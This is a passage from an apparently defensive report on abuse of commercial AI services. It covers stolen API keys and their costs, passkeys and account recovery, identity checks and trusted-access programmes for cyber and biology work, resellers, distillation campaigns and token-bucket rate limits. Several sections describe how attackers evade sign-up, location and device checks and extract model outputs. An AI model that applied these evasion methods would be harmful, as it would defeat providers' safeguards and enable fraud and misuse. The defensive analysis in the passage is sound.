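Those figures work out to about $2 a call and 17 calls a second. At that rate, the victim's losses would pass Brucato's worst-day figure in about 22 minutes. Jet Night would need to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in what the victim lost in an afternoon.

The $1 million loss may have built up over more than the eight hours. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's headline figures of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. Kirk and Unit 42 describe losses of a similar size, but nobody has named a victim, so the three reports may concern one incident or several.

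### The ShinyHunters key

Some thieves steal AI keys less for the free computing power than because the account is in someone else's name. ShinyHunters is a loose criminal group known for stealing company data and threatening to publish it. During several of its intrusions, affiliates took a target's AI keys from the target's software suppliers. According to Anthropic, they then used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an online identity service and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used the key to work on a shop for stolen payment cards, which he had disguised as a French police website.

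Anthropic lists three things that a stolen key gives its holder: something to sell, computing power that someone else pays for, and cover, because the provider's records point to the key's owner. The cover probably helps explain how the key lasted three weeks. Someone reselling access at $125,000 an hour will be noticed the same day, but a few people running intrusions may use no more than one busy programmer, which a company with many programmers may not notice.

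A hacktivist in the same report was more careful. He collected keys from public software packages, tested them and rotated his requests among them, so his traffic blended in with each key owner's. He worked this way for a month against political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that criminals can now buy a ready-made autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys in criminal forums.

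Some thieves want models that the public cannot use. The group that tricked the AI vendor's testing system then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes. Anthropic says all of them failed, in a report that covers only its own models up to August 2026. The attempt shows that an account with special access is itself a target, and that the weak point may be a contractor or tester who holds the key.

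### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

An ordinary fake login page works by relay. The victim types a password and a six-digit code, the page forwards both to the real site within seconds, and the attacker is logged in. The code doesn't help, because the victim can be fooled into typing it anywhere. A passkey leaves the victim nothing to type:

1. When the user creates a passkey, the phone or security key generates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and gives the other, the public key, to the website. It stores the private key under the website's exact address.
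2. At login, the website sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which address the page really came from. If the device holds a passkey for that address, the user approves with a fingerprint, a PIN or a tap, and the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

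A fake page fails at the third step because the device looks for a passkey that matches the page's exact address and finds none. The address may differ from the real one by a single letter, which a hurried person will miss. If the fake page passes along a challenge from the real site, the browser still reports the fake address, and the real site would reject any signed response that contained it. Stealing the website's database doesn't help an attacker either, because it holds only public keys.

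A passkey protects only the login. Once the login succeeds, the website gives the browser a session token, which malware can copy from a passkey user as easily as from anyone else. Kirk describes thieves loading stolen tokens into browsers that imitate the victim's machine, which logs them in without a login page. Passkeys can't protect API keys, because software presents the key automatically, with no person present to use a passkey.

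Attackers can also bypass the passkey. If the account still accepts a password, they can use the fake page to collect that instead. If the provider sends recovery links by email, an attacker who controls the mailbox can get in. An intruder already in the account may also register their own passkey. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, has circulated an article by the blogger Deepak Gupta about attackers doing this.

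### Advanced Account Security

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that blocks most of these routes into an account. It launched on 30 April for personal ChatGPT accounts and also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, under the same login. Users who turn it on can no longer sign in with a password or recover the account by email or text message. They get an email whenever someone logs in, and their sessions expire sooner, which limits how long a stolen token is useful. OpenAI also stops training its models on their conversations. Google, Microsoft and GitHub already use the same sign-in standards, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*.

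The setting is optional for most people. OpenAI has required it since 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for vetted security researchers, when they use its most capable and permissive cyber models. Organisations in the scheme could instead attest that their company login resists phishing.

OpenAI tightened the rule on 1 September. Individual members now need a hardware-backed passkey, or they go back to the models everyone else gets. An ordinary passkey may sync across its owner's devices through a cloud account, so someone who breaks into that account might obtain a copy. A hardware-backed passkey stays in a physical key that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone, and no one can copy it remotely.

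Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the requirement will make it far more expensive to collect and resell compromised accounts. Yubico makes hardware security keys and supplies them to OpenAI's customers, and it gives no figures for the effect. The reasoning is sound for phishing, since a thief would have to steal a physical object from each victim. It is weaker for malware on a researcher's laptop, which can steal the session after a genuine login. Hardware keys also don't stop a vetted member from deliberately sharing access.

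### The risk of permanent lockout

Removing recovery routes that attackers could use also removes them for owners. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, the setting requires at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and a set of recovery keys that the user must save. Each key works once, and after someone enters one, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account. The delay gives the owner some time to notice an intruder who has found the keys, but it also keeps an honest user out for two days.

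OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password, remove the setting or add a new sign-in method. This protects the owner from a fraudster who impersonates them to support staff, but it also means that an owner who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account for good.

The risk of a lockout depends mostly on where people keep their security keys and recovery keys. Someone who carries two security keys and a printed sheet of recovery keys in the same laptop bag can lose all three in a single theft, so it is safer to keep one at home, one at work and one with a relative. OpenAI designed the setting for journalists and dissidents, who are more likely than most people to have a bag seized.

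The trade seems reasonable for a security researcher with access to restricted models. A lockout would mean opening a new account and reapplying for access, while a takeover could give a criminal access to those models. The trade is probably a bad one for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, and OpenAI is right to leave the setting off by default. To protect everybody, a provider could encourage passkeys and keep a slow, well-checked recovery route. That would stop most phishing, although a determined impostor could still try to get in through recovery.

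### Looking after API keys

Since no one is present when software uses an API key, defences have to limit where the key can leak, how long it works and what it gives access to.

Secret scanning looks for leaked keys in public code. A provider gives its keys a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix. A code-hosting site checks each new public file for that format and reports any match to the provider, which confirms the key is live and revokes it. Revocation needs to be automatic, because Unit 42 has seen attackers load exposed credentials into a proxy service within minutes. Scanning cannot find a key that malware took from a laptop. Automatic revocation can also take the owner's product offline without warning if the product was using the revoked key.

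Short-lived credentials replace the permanent key. The customer's software proves its identity to a central service and receives a credential that expires after a set time, such as an hour, so a copy in an old file no longer works. However, malware that stays on the machine can take each new credential as it arrives, and an intruder with enough rights can create permanent keys. ShinyHunters affiliates created keys in their victims' cloud accounts to keep access after the owners replaced the stolen ones.

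Narrow permissions limit the damage an attacker can do with a stolen key that still works. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports Google's advice to restrict which models each key can use and how much it can use them. For example, a key for a customer-service bot needs access to only one cheap model and doesn't need permission to create other keys or change billing settings.

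An address allowlist makes an API key work only from network addresses the owner has approved. It is a strong control for a company whose software runs on a few fixed servers, but awkward for developers who work from home or for cloud software whose address keeps changing. An attacker already inside the company's network can still send requests from an approved address.

Budget alerts tell the owner when spending passes a set amount or departs from its usual level. They work only if the billing data is current and someone reads the message. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can switch the alerts off, and Unit 42 has seen attackers do this and remove billing limits.

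### A key leaks at noon

Suppose a developer publishes a key by mistake at 12:00 and a thief starts using it at 12:10. Without any of these controls, the owner finds out at 20:10, eight hours after the thief started. The table gives the loss for a fast thief, who spends $125,000 an hour as in the Jet Night case, and for a slower one, who spends $100,000 a day, or about $4,170 an hour. Each row includes only one control, and the timings are assumptions.

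| Control | What happens | Loss, fast thief | Loss, slower thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The owner revokes the key at 20:10 | $1,000,000 | $33,000 |
| Secret scanning with automatic revocation | The key stops working at 12:15 | $10,400 | $350 |
| One-hour credential | It expires at 12:30 | $42,000 | $1,400 |
| Narrow permissions | The key works only with a model at a tenth of the price | $100,000 | $3,300 |
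| Address allowlist | The provider refuses every request from the thief | $0 | $0 |
| Budget alert | The billing data is an hour behind, and the owner takes 30 minutes to act | $188,000 | $6,300 |

The fast thief would pass a $1,000 alert threshold in 29 seconds, so nearly all the loss in the last row comes from delays in the billing data and the response. A hard spending cap would not depend on anyone's response, but it would also cut off the owner's software while it was in force.

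The order changes if malware took the key from the developer's laptop and is still there. Secret scanning finds nothing, and the thief can get a new one-hour credential whenever the old one expires, so the loss with either control is again $1,000,000 in the fast case. The allowlist still blocks the thief unless the requests go through the laptop itself. Narrow permissions and the alert work as well as before. An owner who can manage only two of these controls should probably choose the allowlist and narrow permissions, because they work even if nobody notices the leak.

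An allowlist would have stopped the hacktivist. He spent a little on each of many keys, so none of the dollar figures would reveal someone like him, and a budget alert might never have gone off.

### Signs that an account has changed hands

A takeover usually leaves traces before the bill arrives. The provider can see some of them and the customer's own administrators can see others:

- Tiny or malformed requests. Thieves test a key before using or selling it. David describes one group that asked for a single token of output each time, and the victim's detection tools missed it. Brucato's intruders sent requests that they knew would fail, because the error message showed whether the credential had access.
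- A service that the customer has never used. In several of Google's cases the attackers switched on AI models in cloud accounts whose owners had not activated them. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical incident.
- Changes to the account's own protections, such as a higher billing limit, disabled alerts or logs, or repeated checks on whether logging is on.
- New credentials. One attacker created and deleted a series of short-lived service accounts, watching the billing page all the while to see how much the victim owed. On a personal account, the equivalent is an unfamiliar passkey or recovery address.
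- One session in two places, for instance a token that moves from an office in Leeds to a hosting company abroad without a new login.
- A sharp change in volume or purpose. A key that has summarised invoices for a year has no obvious reason to start scanning other companies' networks.

Most of these warning signs can have innocent explanations. Developers send tiny requests to check that their software works, companies launch products and usage jumps overnight, and people travel or turn on a VPN. Several signs together are stronger evidence of a takeover. Activity from a new country may justify asking the user to log in again. If, within ten minutes, the account also disables an alert and sends its first request to an expensive model, that justifies suspending the key and calling the customer.

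### Returning an account to its owner

When someone uses a stolen API key, the key's owner looks like the attacker. Closing the whole account would punish the victim and might destroy the records needed to understand the theft. The provider can instead stop the immediate misuse by revoking the stolen key and ending all open sessions. This will also stop any of the customer's own software that relies on the key, so large customers benefit from practising the switch to a replacement key in advance.

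The owner needs a clean device before changing the password, because malware on an infected computer will send the new login to the thief. From the clean device, the owner can end every session again, set up new sign-in methods and issue new keys. Kirk recommends tools that log a user out of all connected services at once. In ChatGPT, users can end all their sessions from the security settings, and those with Advanced Account Security can replace their recovery keys, which cancels the old set.

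The owner then has to remove whatever the intruder added, including extra keys, service accounts, passkeys, recovery addresses and connected tools. The owner also has to restore the earlier settings for billing limits, alerts and logs. If the owner replaces only the stolen key, the intruder may get back in with another one.

Sometimes the intruder has changed the email address, and two people claim the same account. The provider then needs evidence from before the takeover, such as an old invoice, the original payment card or a device the owner had used for months. Recent activity is much weaker evidence, because the intruder produced it. For a company account, the provider can also call a contact whose number it already has on file.

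The bill is often the hardest damage to undo. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money, and the cost could bankrupt a small business. Providers can argue that customers are responsible for their own keys, and refunding every claim would encourage people to run up large bills and falsely report a theft. But many providers set no spending limit by default, and they are better placed than a small customer to notice that an account has gone from $50 a day to $125,000 an hour.

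## Deciding who may open an account and use restricted capabilities

Attackers who cannot take over a genuine account can open a fraudulent one if their details pass the provider's checks. Alibaba's first pool of accounts got past the checks on email, payment and location. Such checks are still worth having because each one makes an account harder to open, and an extraction campaign has to open thousands while an honest customer needs only one.

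### Checks at sign-up

A program that creates email addresses in bulk can confirm each one in a few seconds, as quickly as an honest user can. Phone numbers are harder to get in quantity, though attackers can rent one for long enough to receive a single text message. The phone check also turns away people who have no number of their own or don't want to link it to their chats. When an attacker passes these checks, the sign-up details often still show that the account is suspect. According to Anthropic, the reseller account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application had a randomly generated email address and became active shortly after it was created. The bird flu researcher had an automatically generated username at a privacy-focused email provider, but so do many honest people who want to avoid spam.

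A payment card links the account to a bank that has already identified the cardholder. Paying customers already have to provide a card, although some people's cards don't work abroad. Attackers use stolen or virtual cards, and the provider may not learn that a card was stolen until its owner disputes the charge weeks later. Free accounts avoid the check. One Iranian operator in Anthropic's report used free accounts in 16 single-member organisations to develop malware.

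A device check compares a new user's browser and hardware with those used by accounts the provider has closed. Most users never notice it, but someone who buys a second-hand laptop or uses a library computer could be matched to a stranger's closed account. To evade the check, an attacker needs software that gives each account a different device fingerprint. Errors in this software can expose the accounts, for instance when a device identified as a phone has the screen size of a desktop monitor.

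Location matters most to a provider that refuses whole countries, as Anthropic does by not selling Claude in China, Russia or Iran. The easiest evidence of a new user's location is their network address, but anyone can change it by renting a server elsewhere or using a virtual private network (VPN). The bird flu researcher did this, as did a Russian team writing software for a drone swarm and a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. At sign-up, honest travellers and VPN users can look the same as people hiding their location. Later, the account's language and working hours may point to another country, or the VPN may drop for a minute and reveal the real address.

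A ban on a country does little if a company there can buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that OpenAI is also tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Honest subsidiaries lose access because of their parent company, and a determined attacker can still hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax did. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an organisation to give its legal name, address and registration number, which identify the company but not necessarily its owner.

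### Identity documents

Showing a government document is the most demanding of these checks, and Anthropic requires it only in some cases. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs that they are reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It also checks other users when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company had not specified which uses would trigger the check.

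The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts physical documents from most countries but rejects scans, phone-based licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. Another company, Persona Identities, runs the check and keeps the images. Anthropic says it can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy them or use them to train models. When the scheme began in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users were still worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

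Most honest users spend a few minutes on the identity check and give up some privacy. Others fail it because their photo is blurry or their passport has expired. Anthropic gives them several attempts and then a form for contacting its staff, but neither helps a person who has no acceptable document.

To pass an identity check, an attacker needs a convincing forgery or a real person willing to show their face. Suppose strangers will verify an account and hand it over for $20 each. A pool of 5,000 accounts then costs $100,000, far less than the $3.2 million that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might have cost at list prices. But if the provider finds and closes the whole pool every week, the attacker has to pay for 13 pools between May and July, or $1.3 million, and recruit 65,000 people. The check is therefore worth much more to a provider that also detects abuse quickly. Signs that someone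 is buying verifications include the same face or document on several accounts and traffic that no single person could produce.

A passport also doesn't establish where its holder lives or works. A Russian passport holder may have lived in Berlin for ten years, and an engineer at a Chinese laboratory may hold a passport from any country.

### Everyone at the start, or only on suspicion

Suppose a million people open accounts in a month, 10,000 of them fraudulently, and 2 per cent of honest people fail an identity check or give up on it. A provider that checks everyone at sign-up loses 19,800 honest customers.

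Now suppose the provider checks only suspicious accounts, and its signals flag 80 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5 per cent of the honest ones. It checks 4,950 honest customers and loses 99 of them. But it never checks 2,000 of the fraudulent accounts, and the other 8,000 can use the model until the signals appear. If that takes three days and each account sends 860 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's did at the campaign's peak, those 8,000 accounts collect more than 20 million exchanges before they are checked. If each sends only six a day, as in Moonshot's relay, they collect 144,000, though accounts with so little traffic might never be flagged.

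All these rates are assumptions, but the difference in honest customers lost is so large that checking customers only when they seem suspicious is probably right for ordinary use. Another drawback of this approach is that an operator who is suddenly asked for a passport learns that the provider has noticed something, and can abandon the account and change whatever gave it away.

Checks made at sign-up go out of date. The Russian drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the drone work in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, and eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Someone reviewing the team at sign-up would have found a few programmers looking for jobs.

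A single successful request for a restricted capability may do harm. OpenAI checks individuals before it grants access to these capabilities. It announced its document checks in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. An individual who wants the restricted cyber capabilities now needs a paid plan and a hardware security key before the identity check can start. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government document and a "know your customer" review, the banking term for establishing who a customer is and what risk they pose. OpenAI refuses applicants under 18 and does not offer the scheme in every region.

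Applicants who fail verification may never learn why. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support representative said the company could not override or explain the result and allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot change a decision. A fraudster who knew which check had failed could fix that detail, but an honest applicant also needs to know what went wrong to correct a mistake. A human reviewer who can overturn a result would therefore help even if the reasons stayed secret.

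Verification errors can also grant access by mistake. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, withdrew access from the individuals affected and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

### Trusted access for cyber work

A trusted access programme gives verified users capabilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. Security work needs such a programme because defenders and criminals often make the same request. For example, a tester may write a program that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is serious, and a criminal would want the same program to break in.

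Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026. OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red, according to its troubleshooting guide.

| Level | Who can get it | What it opens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business check; organisations must replace API keys every seven days |
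| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | For individuals, an identity check and a hardware key |
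| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from the stronger Astra model; the GPT-5.6 Cyber model | Approval of the organisation; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or edited test report. The one-year rule excludes newly formed shell companies, but it also excludes genuine start-ups that are just as new.

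AppSec Santa (2026) describes running into Claude's cyber block one morning and getting approval that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approved users still have limits. At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, attacks that knock services offline and the mass destruction of data. It also requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse later. At the two higher levels, if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users, which makes it harder for a member to share its access with a large group of outsiders.

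These conditions make abuse riskier, but an approved firm may still employ a dishonest tester. OpenAI says on its application form for organisations that it doesn't expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

### Dual-use biology

Anthropic wants biologists to go through trusted access as well, and bases its argument on the five biology cases in its September report. In the first two, which involved chikungunya and bird flu research, its classifiers worked as intended because the subject matter was dangerous enough for them to detect.

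The other three cases were harder. The orthopoxvirus application proposed deleting a gene to make the virus weaker in mice. Knowing which genes help the virus escape the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to strengthen it, but Claude treated the project as one to weaken a virus and helped. A fourth researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and software for optimising them. The stated aim was to find new painkillers, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. In the fifth case, a researcher redesigned toxins in a largely therapeutic context and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

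Anthropic's classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that trusted access is "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

If an honest scientist and a weapons researcher send the same words, a classifier that uses only those words must classify both requests the same way. Information about the account can distinguish them. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with a toxin, one of them means harm, and vetting turns away nine in ten people who mean harm and one in five honest scientists. The chance that an approved user means harm would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000, but about 2,000 honest scientists would be refused.

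It is much less certain whether vetting can do that well. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher could pass an identity check today and sincerely describe a harmless project. The people in Anthropic's five cases were also working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. In practice, trusted access in biology therefore means deciding which institutions and governments to trust, and an identity document helps little with that decision.

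The restrictions also affect much legitimate research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to the less capable Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in testing, mainly for health and educational questions. Questions about professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, as one would expect if the remaining difficulty is judging users' intent.

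Approved biologists can use Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. When it launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biological work and has a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology offering, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

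### Objections to gatekeeping

The critique *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cyber programme to how banks sort their customers. Banks learn what is normal for each customer and look harder at risky ones, and Anthropic similarly treats offensive security work as high-risk. The critique questions whether Anthropic is worried about safety or about its own liability for AI-assisted break-ins. It may well be both, but the motive doesn't show whether the checks work.

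The power to choose who gets the best tools is a more serious concern. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which probably favours people with established reputations. Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. If the restricted models are much better at finding flaws, these decisions will also affect which security firms win business.

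The conditions themselves also exclude some people. Hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries, and people with limited vision or dexterity may struggle to use them, as Forrester points out. Biologists outside the United States had to wait for Mythos 5.1 regardless of their qualifications. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

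This is a good reason to publish the criteria, accept several kinds of evidence and let someone outside the company review refusals, but not to give everyone exploit-writing tools. Anthropic does the first two for cyber work, and its separate route for small testing firms is a sensible example. Neither company's rules mention outside review.

### Customers behind a reseller

Most of these checks apply to the account holder. When the holder is a cloud company, a routing service or a business with its own app, the model's developer may know nothing about the person typing. The orthopoxvirus account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform. The operator was back within days, and scientists on the platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero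 data retention. Within weeks, the operator was also using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Anthropic has partly closed this gap for its restricted cyber capabilities. A customer who buys through a cloud company must link the cloud account to a verified Anthropic account and run a command to prove that they administer it. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic approves managed services in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and clients receive finished work without prompting the model. It does not yet approve products that let customers prompt Claude directly.

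Amazon Bedrock customers have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data for misuse checks in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer also does any human review, according to Anthropic. This arrangement suits a hospital with confidential records but would be a poor safeguard against a reseller trying to hide misuse, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts as eligible.

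Ordinary access has no equivalent. A know-your-customer rule could require resellers to verify each customer's identity and ownership, keep records for investigators and attach a fixed code to that customer's requests. The code need not reveal the customer's name, so a routing service could protect its customer list from a developer that sells to the same people. The developer could then see that one customer among thousands was sending extraction prompts and have that customer cut off, instead of having to rely on the routing service to find the culprit or block everyone who uses the service.

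Under the duty, honest customers would lose some privacy and small routers would have to spend some money. An attacker could still get five codes by signing up with five routers, unless the routers compared records. Proxy services that already use stolen cards would ignore the rules, although they would find it harder to hide behind legitimate resellers. A reseller that is a shell company, like MiniMax's, could vouch for its own customers, so someone else would have to verify who owns the reseller.

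## Setting rate limits and spending caps

Some fraudulent accounts will pass every check at sign-up. The provider can still restrict how much each one takes with a spending cap or a rate limit, which caps requests or tokens over a period of time. To prevent copying, these limits have to stop an attacker from getting enough answers to noticeably improve another model. How many answers that takes depends heavily on what the other model can already do.

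### How much a given number of answers teaches

In the study that simulated disguised campaigns, Khilar also measured how much small student models learned from different numbers of exchanges. One student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could already solve about a third of the problems in GSM8K, a standard school mathematics test. It gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900. Khilar concludes that this student already had the skill and learned only the format of the answers, for which 100 examples were enough. A larger student on a harder test also levelled off, gaining 12.0 points from 1,000 exchanges and 11.6 from 4,000.

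SmolLM2-360M solved only 14 of 400 problems before training. It lacked the skill, and it kept improving as the number of exchanges grew:

| Exchanges | Total gain in points | Gain per extra 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 0.8 |

Returns diminish quickly as a campaign grows, which makes limits less effective. Cutting this campaign from 10,000 exchanges to 1,000 would remove 90 per cent of the traffic but only 53 per cent of the gain. Under a cap, though, disguising a campaign reduces how much an attacker can extract, because ordinary users' questions use up allowance and teach the student nothing. When Khilar replaced half of a campaign's prompts with such questions, the student learned about as much as it would have from a campaign half the size.

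These gains come from only two training runs, which used answers from a public dataset instead of a live model. The student model was also so small that a provider can't use the results to estimate how many exchanges a large laboratory needs. The pattern of diminishing returns is more likely to hold in other settings than the exact numbers are.

A small collection can be more useful if its questions are well chosen. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models and picked out 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training a much larger student on those 1,000 raised its score on a competition for strong American school mathematicians from 8 to 15 out of 30. The student scored 16 when trained on all 59,000 and 11 when trained on a random 1,000. It already knew a lot of mathematics,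 so it may mostly have learned to use what it knew. An attacker who copied the method would also need far more than 1,000 exchanges, because the researchers chose questions partly by the length of their traces, which had to be collected first.

Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work (long tasks in which the model uses tools) from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. It gives no figures, so providers can't use the finding to choose a limit. But the finding suggests that the largest campaigns collected more exchanges than they needed, so halving one of them might have given little protection.

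Some researchers doubt that copied answers carry much capability. Khilar cites Gudibande and colleagues (2024), who found that imitating a proprietary model transfers its style far more than its ability. The volume of copied answers is also too small for DeepSeek to have learned most of what its models know from Claude. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 1,250 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to about 190 million tokens, or roughly 0.001% of that total. The 12.1 million exchanges from July come to about 0.1%.

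But a token of well-chosen reasoning may be worth far more than one of ordinary web text, as the 1,000 questions in *s1* showed. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and grades can guide training while adding very few tokens. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues for sanctions on the laboratories, but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure what a campaign achieved and that the benefit probably depends on the skill targeted and on how well the laboratory uses the data. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. That seems about right, since distillation is probably valuable as a finishing step for a laboratory that already has a strong model but does little to make up for lacking one.

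No number of answers is safe for a provider to allow. Any limit that customers would tolerate would still let someone collect a hundred answers, but it can slow down a laboratory that wants millions and make the collection more expensive.

### How a token bucket works

A rate limit that resets its counter to zero every minute can let through a burst of twice the limit. If the limit is 60 requests a minute, a customer can send 60 in the last second before the reset and another 60 in the first second after it, for a total of 120 in two seconds.

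Anthropic's API instead uses a method called a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The "tokens" are permits to send a request, not fragments of words. Suppose a customer's bucket holds at most 10 permits and gains one every second. Each request uses one permit, and the provider refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

| Time | Permits in the bucket | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Permits left |
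|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

By the last row the bucket would have held 17 permits, but it cannot hold more than 10. The customer can therefore save up for a short burst but can't save a quiet night's permits for the morning. In any period of *T* seconds, the provider accepts at most

10 + *T* requests.

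A token bucket that starts with 10 requests and refills at one per second allows up to 12 requests in two seconds, 70 in a minute and 86,410 in a day. The initial 10 make almost no difference to the daily total. Bucket size therefore matters for preventing sudden overload, but limiting extraction depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, and customers must stay within all three. For most models, text that the system has recently processed and stored does not count towards the input limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80 per cent of them are already stored. This helps a company that attaches the same manual to every question, but it also helps an extraction campaign that puts the same long instruction in every request. The output limit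 is more useful than the input limit against copying, because it has no such exemption and output is what a distiller wants.

OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. A thief with a large company's key would have to increase traffic gradually or run into errors. The rule would not affect a campaign spread over thousands of small accounts, because none of them would get near 1 million tokens a minute.

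### Usage tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort API customers into tiers and raise the limits as a customer moves up. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so creating more keys does not raise them. In the table, Anthropic's rates are for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's are for its Astra, Sol and Terra models. Both companies have a tier called Build, but the two tiers are unrelated.

| Tier | How an organisation gets there | Most it can use in a month | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
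|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Evaluation | Starting point for some new customers | Below Start | Below Start | Below Start |
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 | 400,000 output |
| Anthropic, Build | The same | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million output |
| Anthropic, Scale | The same | $200,000 | 13,000 | 2 million output |
| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
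| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |

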